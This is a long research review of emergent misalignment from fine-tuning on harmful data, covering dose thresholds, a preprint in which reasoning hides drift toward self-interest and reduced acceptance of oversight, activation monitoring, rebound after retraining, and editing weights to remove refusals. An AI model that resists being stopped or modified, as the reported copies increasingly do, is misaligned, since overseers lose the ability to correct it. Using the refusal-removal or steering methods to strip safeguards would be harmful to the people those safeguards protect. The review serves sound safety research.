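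A share is also hard to interpret without the size of the training set, because it doesn't fix the number of harmful examples. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models repeatedly on their own outputs, a 25 percent share means 5 harmful prompts out of 20. Compliance with harmful requests still rose in three of the four setups at that share. *Surgery* (2026) holds the share at 10 percent and increases the number of examples from 1,000 to 2,500. The harmful score rose by 4.4 points under one defense, ConstrainedSFT, but stayed between 8 and 9 under the paper's own defense.

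The choice of harmless examples also matters. *GradShield* (2026) fixes the total at 1,000 examples and varies the harmful share from 10 to 90 percent, but it draws the harmless examples from a set of dialogue summaries and the harmful ones from a different collection. Raising the harmful share therefore also changes the subject and format of the training data. Kaplan avoids this because both answers in each pair respond to the same question.

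Nesting the doses, so that larger ones keep the harmful answers of smaller ones, is useful because harmful examples differ in strength. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some cause much more misalignment than others, and that the most damaging ones differ between models. If each dose were drawn separately at random, a 50 percent set could happen to contain weaker examples than a 25 percent set. Nesting prevents that reversal, but chance can still affect the results because all of Kaplan's doses come from one random ordering of the questions. A second ordering would show how much the curve depends on which harmful examples came first.

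### The tests and their precision

Kaplan trained Qwen on data that was 0, 1, 5, 7.5, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95, 99 or 100 percent harmful, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on data that was 0, 75, 90 or 100 percent harmful. Each run used two epochs, LoRA at rank 16 and a learning rate of 0.00004. The harmful answers are subtly bad medical advice from a dataset by Turner and colleagues (2025).

Besides self-interest, he tested whether the copies accepted oversight, using 30 questions about being stopped or modified, each in six paraphrases. He counted only unconditional acceptance as aligned. He took the harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The copies also answered 240 medical questions from outside the training set, which showed whether they had learned to give bad advice at all.

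Kaplan calls the difference in aligned rate between a copy and the zero-dose control "drift". Before interpreting any drift, he ran a null test, comparing each copy's two samples of answers to see how often his method finds a drift where none exists. The 95 percent confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases for self-interest, 1 of 40 for oversight and none for harmful requests. About 2 in 40 would be expected by chance.

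He defines the smallest detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors. An observed drift is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the true drift must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for the result to be significant 80 percent of the time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. The smallest detectable drift was 3 to 11 points on the self-interest test, depending on the model and setting, and 11 to 23 points on the harmful-request test, which makes that test far too coarse for a 5-point margin.

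A better judge would have reduced the variability only slightly. When the judge scored 600 answers a second time, it gave 98.5 percent of them the same label. In the comparisons where Kaplan broke the variability down by source, the judge's inconsistency caused 2 to 16 percent of it, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness.

Averaging across dispositions can hide a large change in one of them. In the preliminary run, an 18-point fall in self-interest became a 2.6-point fall in the average over all seven dimensions, which is within the noise. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the same problem with a widely used set of eight questions, on which models with equal misalignment rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

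### Two curves from the same weights

Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a setting turns this off. Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned copies with reasoning on and off. The table shows self-interest drift, in points below the control, and the share of medical questions answered with harmful advice.

| Harmful share | Drift, Qwen, reasoning off | Drift, Qwen, reasoning on | Drift, Llama | Harmful advice, Qwen, off | Harmful advice, Qwen, on |
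|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7 | 0.0 | not trained | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.0 | 0.9 | not trained | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | 30.4 | 1.2 | 18.6 | 42% | 2% |
| 90% | 36.1 | 8.7 | 26.5 | 51% | 4% |
| 100% | 42.9 | 12.1 | 30.6 | 54% | 7% |

With reasoning off, the aligned rate on self-interest fell steadily as the share of harmful data rose, from 87.8 percent in the control to 44.8 percent in the copy trained only on harmful advice. With reasoning on, the test showed no effect up to 75 percent harmful data, although training had already changed the weights at much lower shares. A researcher who ran only the test with reasoning on would wrongly conclude that the model resists harmful training until almost all of its training data is harmful.

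Reasoning still hid most of the drift after it became visible. At 100 percent harmful data, it removed 31 of the 43 points.

With reasoning off, the 90 percent interval for the drift at 25 percent harmful data runs from a loss of 9.2 points to a gain of 0.3, so the copy may not have drifted at all. The static width estimated from these data with a 5-point margin is about 26 percent, but interpolation would put it near 14 percent if the true loss at that dose were 9.2 points, or near 34 percent if there were a gain of 0.3. Llama's width is even less certain because no copy was trained with a share of harmful data between 0 and 75 percent.

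The other tests changed less evenly. With reasoning off, Qwen's acceptance of oversight fell by 10 points at 75 percent harmful data and by 17 to 20 points at the two highest doses. With reasoning on, the oversight results were too fragile to support a conclusion. Training on correct advice alone also reduced refusals. Qwen's control with reasoning off refused harmful requests 31 points less often than the unmodified model, and Llama's control refused them 19 points less often.

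He trained both models on risky or prudent financial advice to see whether the effect was specific to medicine. The risky advice lowered self-interest alignment by 41 points in Llama, more than medical advice did, but by only 6 points in Qwen with reasoning on. The 6-point drop is no longer significant if you leave out answers that take no position.

### Readings from inside the model

Kaplan checked the behavioral results against the models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers while a model processes text. His method comes from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026). For each of seven traits, they write five instructions that call for the trait and five that contradict it, and pair each instruction with 30 questions. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction for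 that trait. They then run 115 neutral prompts through a fine-tuned copy and measure how far its average activation has moved along each direction.

Power-seeking is the trait closest to the self-interest test. The table gives each Qwen measurement as a percentage of its value at 100 percent harmful data. The two behavioral measurements were taken with reasoning off.

| Harmful share | Power-seeking reading | Self-interest drift | Harmful medical advice |
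|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 11% | 15% |
| 50% | 49% | 35% | 46% |
| 75% | 71% | 71% | 78% |
| 90% | 94% | 84% | 94% |

All three measurements increase together, which supports Kaplan's claim that the change was already in the weights when the test with reasoning on showed nothing. Their joint increase is weaker evidence that the reading measures power-seeking, because training on correct medical advice alone moved the reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, although the control became no less aligned on self-interest. Nghiem and colleagues found a similar overlap in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, where training on school mathematics moved the readings in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. An internal reading is therefore evidence of harm only when compared with a matched control.

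Results here also depend on the random seed used in training. Two copies trained on identical data with different seeds differed by 16 percent of the full shift on power-seeking and by more than 20 percent on two other traits. Changing the test prompts moved the readings by only 1 to 3 percent, so error bars based on the prompts alone greatly understate the uncertainty.

Other methods seem to detect smaller shares of harmful data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* tracks an internal feature that is active on text by morally questionable characters. In GPT-4o, the feature's activation rose when 5 percent of the training data was harmful, while the misalignment score was still zero. Parekh (2026) reports in *CANARY* that changes in activations reveal harmful medical data at a share of 1 percent, but that the model's outputs show no sign of it below 7.5 percent.

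The second half of Parekh's claim is weak. His output test uses 30 prompts and counts as positive only if more than 5 percent of the answers are harmful, which means at least two. A model that answers harmfully 5 percent of the time would give fewer than two harmful answers in more than half of such tests. In Kaplan's data, the power-seeking reading had not changed when 7.5 percent of the training data was harmful, so whether internal measurements detect a change early depends on the method.

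### Cutting the reasoning short or replacing it

Kaplan tested how much reasoning it takes to hide the drift by capping the number of tokens the model could use to reason before answering. At 75 percent harmful data, self-interest drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens, although in most of these short runs the model was cut off before it finished reasoning. At 100 percent harmful data, drift fell from 40 points to 20 after 256 tokens and leveled off at about 16 with longer reasoning.

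In a further experiment, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either dots or one repeated sentence about thinking carefully. At 75 percent harmful data, drift was 23 points without reasoning, 15 with either filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning, so the content of the reasoning matters. Whether filler helps at all is less clear, because the interval excluded zero in only one of four comparisons between filler and no reasoning, and he added these comparisons after seeing the data. He had first tried filler with real content, but after one such passage, about planning a trip to Kyoto, most of the model's answers were about the trip.

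The model might also have reached a selfish position in its reasoning and then given an acceptable answer, so Kaplan had the judge score the end of the reasoning as well. At 75 percent harmful data, misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. At 100 percent, the opposite was more common, with aligned reasoning before a misaligned answer in 22 of 335 cases. The check is rough because Kaplan had validated the judge only on answers.

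He also placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation, without any training, and found no drift in the unmodified Qwen. But he ran this test only with reasoning on, the setting that hid a 30-point loss elsewhere, so harmful examples in a prompt might still cause drift when reasoning is off.

### Three explanations

Kaplan offers three explanations, which can all be partly true. The first is that fine-tuning may have changed mainly how the model answers directly, because none of the training examples contained reasoning. Any reasoning phase would then move the model back toward its older behavior. This fits the filler result, if that result is real. Kaplan proposes testing this explanation by training on the same answers with reasoning included, to see whether the drift still disappears.

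According to the second explanation, deliberation allows the original safety training to regain its influence. The advantage of real reasoning over filler supports this. However, reasoning does not make models safer in general. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) tested unmodified Qwen3 models on three sets of harmful requests and found them less safe with reasoning on. On one of these sets, the 32-billion-parameter model's misalignment rate was 23 percent with reasoning and 8 percent without.

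The third is a ceiling on the aligned rate. Reasoning raises this rate for every copy, including the control, so the copies can differ less. Kaplan thinks this can explain only part of the effect, because a 30-point drift is far larger than a ceiling could hide.

A rough calculation suggests that a ceiling effect could explain more of the reduction in drift than he allows. Suppose reasoning only multiplies every copy's odds of an aligned answer by the same factor. With 4,096 tokens of reasoning, the control's aligned rate rises from 84.4 to 96.7 percent, so its odds rise from 5.4 to 29.3, a factor of 5.4. The copy at 75 percent harmful data starts at 63.5 percent, or odds of 1.74. Multiplying these by 5.4 gives 9.4, or an aligned rate of 90.4 percent. The drift would shrink from 20.9 points to 6.3, even though both copies' odds rose by the same factor.

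The table compares these predictions with the drifts Kaplan measured, in points.

| Reasoning allowed | Control's aligned rate | 75% harmful, measured | 75% harmful, ceiling alone | 100% harmful, measured | 100% harmful, ceiling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 20.9 | 20.9 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| 256 tokens | 93.9% | 4.7 | 10.7 | 20.4 | 24.3 |
| 1,024 tokens | 94.7% | 1.7 | 9.5 | 15.6 | 22.0 |
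| 4,096 tokens | 96.7% | 4.4 | 6.3 | 16.9 | 15.4 |

At 100 percent harmful data, the ceiling explains most of the reduction, and all of it at the longest budget. At 75 percent, it leaves a clear part of the reduction unexplained with 256 and 1,024 tokens, but hardly any with 4,096. The same calculation predicts a drift of about 12 points at 75 percent in the main experiment, while Kaplan measured 1.2. Something besides the ceiling therefore seems to affect that result, unless the gap comes from how he handled unfinished answers. The calculation ignores differences between questions, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

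Harder questions would help separate the explanations. If the control scored around 70 percent even with reasoning on, a ceiling effect could hide much less drift. A finer scoring scale does not solve the problem. Kaplan had a second judge grade the answers from 1 to 7, but 97 percent of the control's answers got a 7, and the grades also failed to show the drift at 75 percent harmful data.

Whatever the cause, a deployer who turns reasoning off gets the drift in full.

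### How firm the contrast is

This single-author preprint covers two small models, one training set size and one group of training settings. Kaplan trained each model once at each dose, except for Qwen at 75 percent and both models at 100 percent, which he trained twice. The drifts at 90, 95 and 99 percent with reasoning on (8.7, 9.6 and 13.6 points) come from single runs but are consistent with each other. His validation of the judge is also limited, since he labeled only 20 of the 60 sample answers himself and an AI assistant labeled all 60.

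With reasoning on, the 75 percent copy is within 3 points of the control, according to an equivalence test, which estimates the largest drift still consistent with the data. But the copies in that series ran on different servers, and the bound doesn't include variation between servers, which can also be as large as 3 points. The reasoning-off series doesn't have this problem.

Discarding unfinished attempts may have made the contrast look clearer than it is. With reasoning on, the control ran out of tokens at least once on 30 percent of the questions, and the copy trained only on harmful data did so on 40 percent. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and kept the answer, he detected a drift of 4.4 points at 75 percent harmful data, so the discarded attempts probably showed more drift than the ones he kept.

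The questions also looked like tests to two judges, who rated them about 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. Drift was no larger or smaller on questions that looked more like tests, but Kaplan had no sample of real user questions for comparison.

None of these problems could erase a difference between 1 and 30 points in the same weights, but they make the exact dose at which drift appears uncertain. Nobody knows whether the hidden range is as wide in larger models. Chua and colleagues (2025), whose work Kaplan discusses, fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on harmful medical advice and found misaligned answers with reasoning on. However, they trained only on all-correct or all-harmful data, and Kaplan's model also shows drift when all the data is harmful.

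### Thresholds depend on the subject

The share of harmful data at which misalignment appears also depends on what the data train the model to do. If they directly train it to comply with harmful requests, a small share is enough to cause most of the damage. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B without a defense had a harmful score of 66.5 after training with 5 percent harmful data and 70.5 with 30 percent. A dose series for this kind of data therefore has to start far below 5 percent.

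Harmful advice or code must make up a much larger share of the training data to affect behavior on unrelated questions. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different proportions of incorrect answers. Mild misalignment appeared at 25 percent incorrect data for subtly wrong health advice, but only at 75 percent for insecure code.

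Part of this difference may arise because they generated the code examples by a different process from the advice, and because models trained on code tend to answer with code, which the judge doesn't count as misaligned. These thresholds also don't carry over to Kaplan's test. OpenAI's definition of misalignment excludes a wish for more power unless the answer is also malicious or promotes something illegal or unethical, so much of what Kaplan counts as self-interest would not count as misaligned.

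In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) report higher thresholds. They also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, with 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent incorrect answers in code, finance, health and law, and repeated each run with three seeds. According to their graphs, mixtures of secure and insecure code did not affect moral alignment. In the other subjects, a noticeable effect appeared only beyond 75 percent incorrect data. For health, that is three times the threshold OpenAI found with the same model and number of examples.

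However, they contradict themselves by calling the effect of 10 to 25 percent incorrect data insignificant in their results section, then warning in their conclusion that such shares can worsen performance and alignment by an order of magnitude. They also have no zero-dose control, since the point they plot at 100 percent correct data is the original GPT-4o without fine-tuning. OpenAI's comparison is more reliable because its researchers also fine-tuned models on fully correct data.

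A threshold also holds only for the prompts used to find it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes, up to 30 percent of which were poisonous, and saw no misaligned answers to generic prompts. But misaligned answers appeared when a prompt contained cues related to the training data.

### More explicit harm is not a larger dose

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested whether openly harmful data does more damage than subtly harmful data at the same share. They used four entirely harmful data sets and rated how explicitly harmful each one was. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each set and counted misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions.

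| Training data | Explicitness rating | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Misalignment peaked at the second-lowest rating and then fell. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that explicitness does not determine the damage. They suggest that the damage depends on how close the harmful task is to broad misbehavior in the model's internal representations, and on how much freedom the training method has to fit the task narrowly.

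The results show that more explicit data don't always do more harm. But they can't isolate the effect of explicitness, because the four sets also differ in subject and style, and each result comes from a single seed. The ranking of subjects by harm also varies. In the three models of *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), financial advice caused the most misalignment, at 34.5 percent, followed by sports at 27.3 percent and medical advice at 26.8 percent. Kaplan's two models also differ, with financial advice causing more drift than medical advice in Llama but less in Qwen.

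OpenAI's experiment gets closer to isolating explicitness because, for each subject, the researchers wrote obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to the same questions. Training on the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since models trained on the obviously wrong answers gave more absurd or satirical responses, which the judge marked as incoherent instead of misaligned.

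The training method can change the result even when the data are identical. Drake and Eberstadt also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on insecure code with LoRA. The rate of misaligned answers was 10.4 percent at rank 1 and 1.3 percent at rank 64, while full fine-tuning of the instruction-tuned model gave 0.3 percent. Drake and Eberstadt say that OpenAI's 75 percent threshold for code comes from full fine-tuning. A model trained with low-rank LoRA might therefore become misaligned at a much smaller share of harmful data.

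## What happens after the perturbation ends

A test right after the perturbation measures only the static width. To study whether the old behavior returns, researchers have to keep training the model, and in most such experiments they train it against the perturbation. The old behavior usually comes back quickly. This could be because traces of it remained in the model or just because the new data taught it again, and few of the experiments distinguish between these explanations.

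### The compression argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* offers a theoretical reason to expect fine-tuned models to drift back toward their pre-training behavior. The argument treats a language model as a file compressor:

1. A model that gives a token probability p can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Better prediction therefore means a shorter file, and lowering the training loss is the same as compressing the data better.
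2. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. The paper assumes that it fits a blend of its data sets in which each counts in proportion to its size.
3. Pre-training data vastly outnumber alignment data, so the blend mostly follows the pre-training text.
4. A small new data set, the perturbation, shifts the blend. The fit to each older data set gets worse at a rate inversely proportional to that data set's size.

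The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the weaker one stretches further. For data set Dᵢ, the formula is

F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKL(P_θ ‖ P_Dᵢ)

Here |Dᵢ|, the size of the data set, acts as the stiffness, and ΔKL, the change in the KL divergence between the model and that data set, acts as the stretch. F is the same for every data set, so if the pre-training set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, a perturbation damages the fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pre-training data.

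The theorem describes a model trained on all three data sets together. In real fine-tuning, the loss covers only the newest data, so it doesn't reward fitting the pre-training text. The proof also assumes that the data follow a power law, which is the paper's main stated theoretical limitation. The spring comparison also fails in that a stretched spring contracts when released, whereas a model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again.

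### The rebound experiments

The paper's first experiment tests whether a model is easier to train back toward an earlier state than forward to a later one. The researchers fine-tuned pre-trained Llama models on a data set split into thirds and saved a checkpoint after each third. They then trained later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones. Going backward gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three data sets, but some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different answers, so the loss could have been lower going backward because earlier checkpoints write more predictable text.

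The second experiment measured rebound. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The decline then leveled off.

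A model that starts with a higher score can fall faster without any rebound. Suppose every 100 unsafe examples halve the distance between a model's score and 20. The first 100 examples then take a model at 90 down to 55 and a model at 60 down to 40. The first model loses 35 points and the second loses 20, but the first is still ahead. In the paper, the order reversed, which is better evidence of rebound than the speed of the fall. However, unsafe examples teach unsafe answers directly, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall would have happened without them.

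The paper also claims that rebound grows with model size and with the amount of pre-training. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later. The same pattern appeared with more pre-training in three checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. But larger models may simply learn faster from any fine-tuning data, including unsafe data, and the three checkpoints come from one run and cover only a 1.5-fold range of training tokens. The paper leaves a quantitative test of whether elasticity increases with size to future work.

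### Where the pull leads

If elasticity is real, it pulls a model toward its pre-training behavior, which may be far from the behavior its developers want. Suppose a model refused 30 percent of harmful requests after pre-training and 90 percent after alignment. If a perturbation lowers its refusal rate to 60 percent, the pull lowers it further. If the perturbation lowers it to 10 percent, the pull raises it, but only to 30 percent.

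For emergent misalignment, the same pull toward pre-training probably looks like recovery. Models that have only been pre-trained are unlikely to answer ordinary questions maliciously very often, so moving back toward their behavior would also reduce misalignment. One model could then lose both its refusals and its misalignment in the same recovery phase. Where the pre-trained weights are available, researchers should run every behavioral test on them too. If the rate of a behavior moves past the pre-trained model's rate and approaches the aligned model's, elasticity alone can't explain the return.

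### Driving force and rebound force

Huang and colleagues derive a formula for how one step of fine-tuning changes the aligned rate. Its simplest version assumes that an answer is a single token and that training on one token doesn't spill over to similar ones. They call this the identity kernel. Let S be the aligned rate, η the step size and pᵢ the share of the training data that consists of answer i. Let aᵢ be the probability of answer i given that the model answers in an aligned way, and uᵢ its probability given that the model doesn't. Then

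ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) × [Σ(aᵢ − uᵢ)pᵢ − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σuᵢ²]

The first sum in the brackets is the driving force. It is positive if the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its unaligned ones. The other two terms form the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current state. The sum of squares is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 if it spreads its answers evenly over ten wordings.

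If a model refuses 90 percent of the time, always in the same words, and spreads its unaligned answers over ten wordings, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If its refusals are also spread over ten wordings, the force is −0.08, about 11 times weaker. The formula therefore predicts that narrow safety training is easier to reverse.

The rebound force in this version doesn't point toward the pre-trained model. It is zero where S Σaᵢ² = (1 − S) Σuᵢ², which means an aligned rate of 50 percent if both kinds of answer are equally varied. If a model refused 30 percent of harmful requests after pre-training, the force would not specifically pull it back toward 30 percent. The rebound force also never acts alone. If the training data are the model's own unfiltered answers, the driving force cancels it exactly, the same result as for self-generated recovery data.

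Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about narrowness by training models on four sets of safe answers to the same harmful prompts. The first set repeated a single refusal sentence, the second used ten such sentences, the third used ordinary refusals written by Qwen3-8B, and the fourth used those refusals rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets reached a lower safety rate. They also lost safety faster during the later training, on both unsafe data and Alpaca, even when the models being compared started from the same safety rate.

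These results fit the formula, but a simpler mechanism might explain the Alpaca runs. A model trained on one refusal sentence may start giving it in reply to harmless requests too, and Alpaca's helpful answers would then directly contradict that habit. Measuring refusals on Alpaca's own prompts at the end of the safety training would show whether this happened. Huang and colleagues say the two forces are too complex to measure in a full language model, and they present their experiments as a consistency check.

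### Forward, reverse, forward again

Huang and colleagues' relearning experiment has three stages. In the safety version, the first stage trains a model on safe answers, the second on unsafe ones and the third on the safe answers again. In the misalignment version, the order is bad advice, good advice, bad advice. A third version uses film reviews. Each stage draws on 8,192 examples, and the first lasts 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 steps. They ran everything with three seeds on pre-trained models that had received only light instruction training.

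In the second stage, every model quickly returned to its starting score, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. Misaligned models lost their misalignment as readily as safe models lost their safety. This result fits poorly with the claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that deeper alignment makes the return faster.

The models with the longest first stage relearned fastest in the third stage, although all of them started it with scores matched to the original baseline. To look for a trace of the earlier training, Huang and colleagues measured the probability that each matched Gemma-2-2B checkpoint assigned to the first-stage data. The table shows the average log-probability per token over the three seeds. Higher (less negative) values mean the model assigned the data a higher probability.

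| Steps in first stage | Safe answers | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | −1.380 | −2.990 | −3.037 | −2.326 |
| 128 | −1.148 | −2.882 | −2.919 | −2.164 |
| 256 | −1.106 | −2.875 | −2.914 | −2.188 |
| 512 | −1.072 | −2.869 | −2.909 | −2.100 |
| 1,024 | −1.044 | −2.863 | −2.902 | −2.143 |

In the first three data columns, the values rise with every increase in first-stage training, in every seed. After 1,024 steps of safety training and its reversal, the model's safety score was back at baseline, but the model gave each token of the safe answers about 40 percent more probability, on a geometric average, than the base model did. The values in the misalignment column stay above the base model's but don't consistently rise or fall as first-stage training increases.

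The gap between the base model and the other rows is hard to interpret because the base model went through neither stage, and the second stage alone may have made answers on these topics more likely. A copy that went through only the second stage would be a better reference. The rise from 128 to 1,024 steps is stronger evidence, but part of it may be memorized wording, since the measurement used the training texts. Measuring with safe answers held out from training would distinguish a lasting disposition from memorized sentences.

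The scores are also matched less exactly than they appear to be. The tolerance was half a percentage point for safety and 3 points for misalignment. With 44 misalignment prompts and a true rate of 10 percent, chance would typically move a score by 4.5 points if each prompt counted once. Choosing the checkpoint closest to the baseline therefore partly selects for scores that are close by chance.

### Why equal scores can hide different states

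The aligned rate is the total probability of all aligned answers, so training can move probability from one aligned answer to another without changing the rate. For example, two models might each refuse 30 percent of the time, by saying either "I can't help" or "No", and split the other 70 percent evenly between two ways of complying.

| | "I can't help" | "No" | Refusal rate | Gain from one step of training on "I can't help" |
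|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without earlier training | 15% | 15% | 30% | 0.147η |
| Model with earlier training | 29% | 1% | 30% | 0.218η |

The second model relearns refusal about 48 percent faster than the first, according to the identity-kernel formula. A behavioral test that counts refusals before the training starts can't distinguish the two models.

Huang and colleagues call the leftover difference a "posterior imprint" and the faster relearning "rehearsal priming." This matters for basin width because a restored model may be less robust than it was before the perturbation. A misaligned model retrained on good advice can score like the control but need fewer harmful examples to become misaligned again. Researchers can check this by giving the restored copy and the control the same second dose and comparing their losses.

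Priming can also help a developer, since earlier alignment may make refusals easier to reinstall after a perturbation. This is still retraining, because the third stage trains the model on examples of the behavior.

### How little benign data re-aligns a model

Emergently misaligned models need little benign training to pass the usual test again. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a few hundred benign examples were enough. When the OpenAI researchers retrained a model on secure code, their main misalignment score recovered within 35 steps, but some of their other measures improved much more slowly. They subtracted the scores of a model trained only on secure code, because any fine-tuning, harmful or not, increased hallucination.

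The main score also recovered before the model's internal state did. When the researchers corrected a code-trained model with health advice, the activity of the "toxic persona" feature, which they had linked to misalignment, fell but stayed above its original level. Like the log-probabilities in Huang's experiment, this suggests behavior can recover while a trace of the perturbation remains.

A second behavioral test may not reveal the trace either. Dubiński and colleagues retrained a copy of GPT-4o on 10,000 chat examples. It then scored about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, but still gave some misaligned answers to prompts resembling its harmful training data.

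The lowest count, Rao and colleagues' 40 examples, came from data with mismatched answer lengths. Length and style could also affect Huang's safety results, since the safe answers came from Qwen3-8B and the unsafe ones from an older data set. Models that relearn safety faster in the third stage may partly be relearning how Qwen writes.

If a small number of benign examples restores alignment, that is not in itself evidence of a pull toward alignment. Suppose 6,000 harmful examples produced the misalignment and 300 benign ones removed it. The misalignment may have appeared after the first few hundred harmful examples, with the rest adding little. A fair comparison would set the number of harmful examples at which misalignment first appears against the number of benign examples at which it disappears, with both runs at the same batch size and learning rate.

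### Refusal returns but the edit stays

Behavior can also recover without the weights returning to where they were. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed refusal from five open models by editing their weights, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions. They found a direction d for refusal from differences in average activations, much as Kaplan's trait readings do, and scaled it to length 1. They then changed each matrix W that writes into the model's main stream of activations to

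W′ = W − d dᵀW

This removes the component of the matrix's output along d. For the Qwen and SOLAR models, they removed only part of that component, and the amount varied between layers. After the edit, they fine-tuned all the weights for 1,024 steps on OpenOrca, a large set of questions with explanatory answers.

The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused. The control is the unedited model after the same fine-tuning, and the recovery fraction is calculated against it.

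| Model | Original | After edit | After fine-tuning | Control | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 99 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 99 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 96 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 98 | 0.86 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 79 | 0.70 |

Glass and colleagues measure recovery against the original model, so SOLAR appears to have recovered completely. But its unedited control rose from 60 to 79 percent with the same training, which leaves the edited copy 17 points behind. If a model must come within 5 points of its control to count as restored, none of the five models qualifies.

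This fine-tuning hardly reversed the edit. The matrices regained on average 1 percent of their lost strength along d, and always less than 2 percent. Across all 20 runs, which included other edits and another training method, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79 percent of the edit. Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along d as along random directions, but in a pattern almost unrelated to the one the edit had removed. The models must therefore have regained refusal in some way other than by reversing the edit. Glass and colleagues did not identify how, and they did not remove d again to test whether the recovered refusals still depended on it.

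Distance from the original weights is limited evidence of whether a model has recovered. Many different sets of weights produce refusals, so a model can start refusing again while its weights are still far from the original ones. A small distance doesn't prove that refusals have returned either, since very small changes in harmful directions can destroy them.

Glass and colleagues deliberately included refusals in the OpenOrca data, about 0.1 percent of the examples, to oppose the edit, so the result doesn't show that a model recovers on its own. They argue that recovery depends on how strongly the training data opposes an edit, and cite a second edit, which made answers shorter and which the data contradicted less. After the same fine-tuning, the three Llama models still gave shorter answers, but Qwen3-14B lost most of the effect and SOLAR lost all of it, so the explanation doesn't fit every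 model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that a scoring model prefers, left refusals at 7 percent on average. It used different data and settings, so the comparison with OpenOrca is weak evidence about the effect of the method itself. The most useful follow-up would be to delete every refusal from OpenOrca and repeat the first experiment. If refusals still returned, and more than in a model that had never learned to refuse, the data could not fully explain their return.

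Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) claim more directly, in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, that the original safety training survives. They compared six models' losses on individual examples before and after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. On harmful content, the losses before and after correlated at 0.77 or more in all six models, and at over 0.99 in four. On ordinary instructions, the correlations were mostly close to zero. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it.

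The correlations don't establish this, because the correlation would be a perfect 1 even if fine-tuning cut the loss on every harmful example in half and made the model far more likely to produce all of them. In this study, the researchers restored safety with a targeted update, choosing its direction to raise the loss on harmful examples while limiting damage to the intended task. This useful repair reduced the rate of harmful answers to 3.0 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.5 percent in Qwen2.5 7B.

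### Recovery while the weights stay fixed

Steering can also change a misaligned model's answers without any training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered one internal feature at a time in four open models. This lowered the misalignment of harmfully fine-tuned models almost to the baseline, and it produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models. The correction comes from the researchers' steering and lasts only while they apply it.

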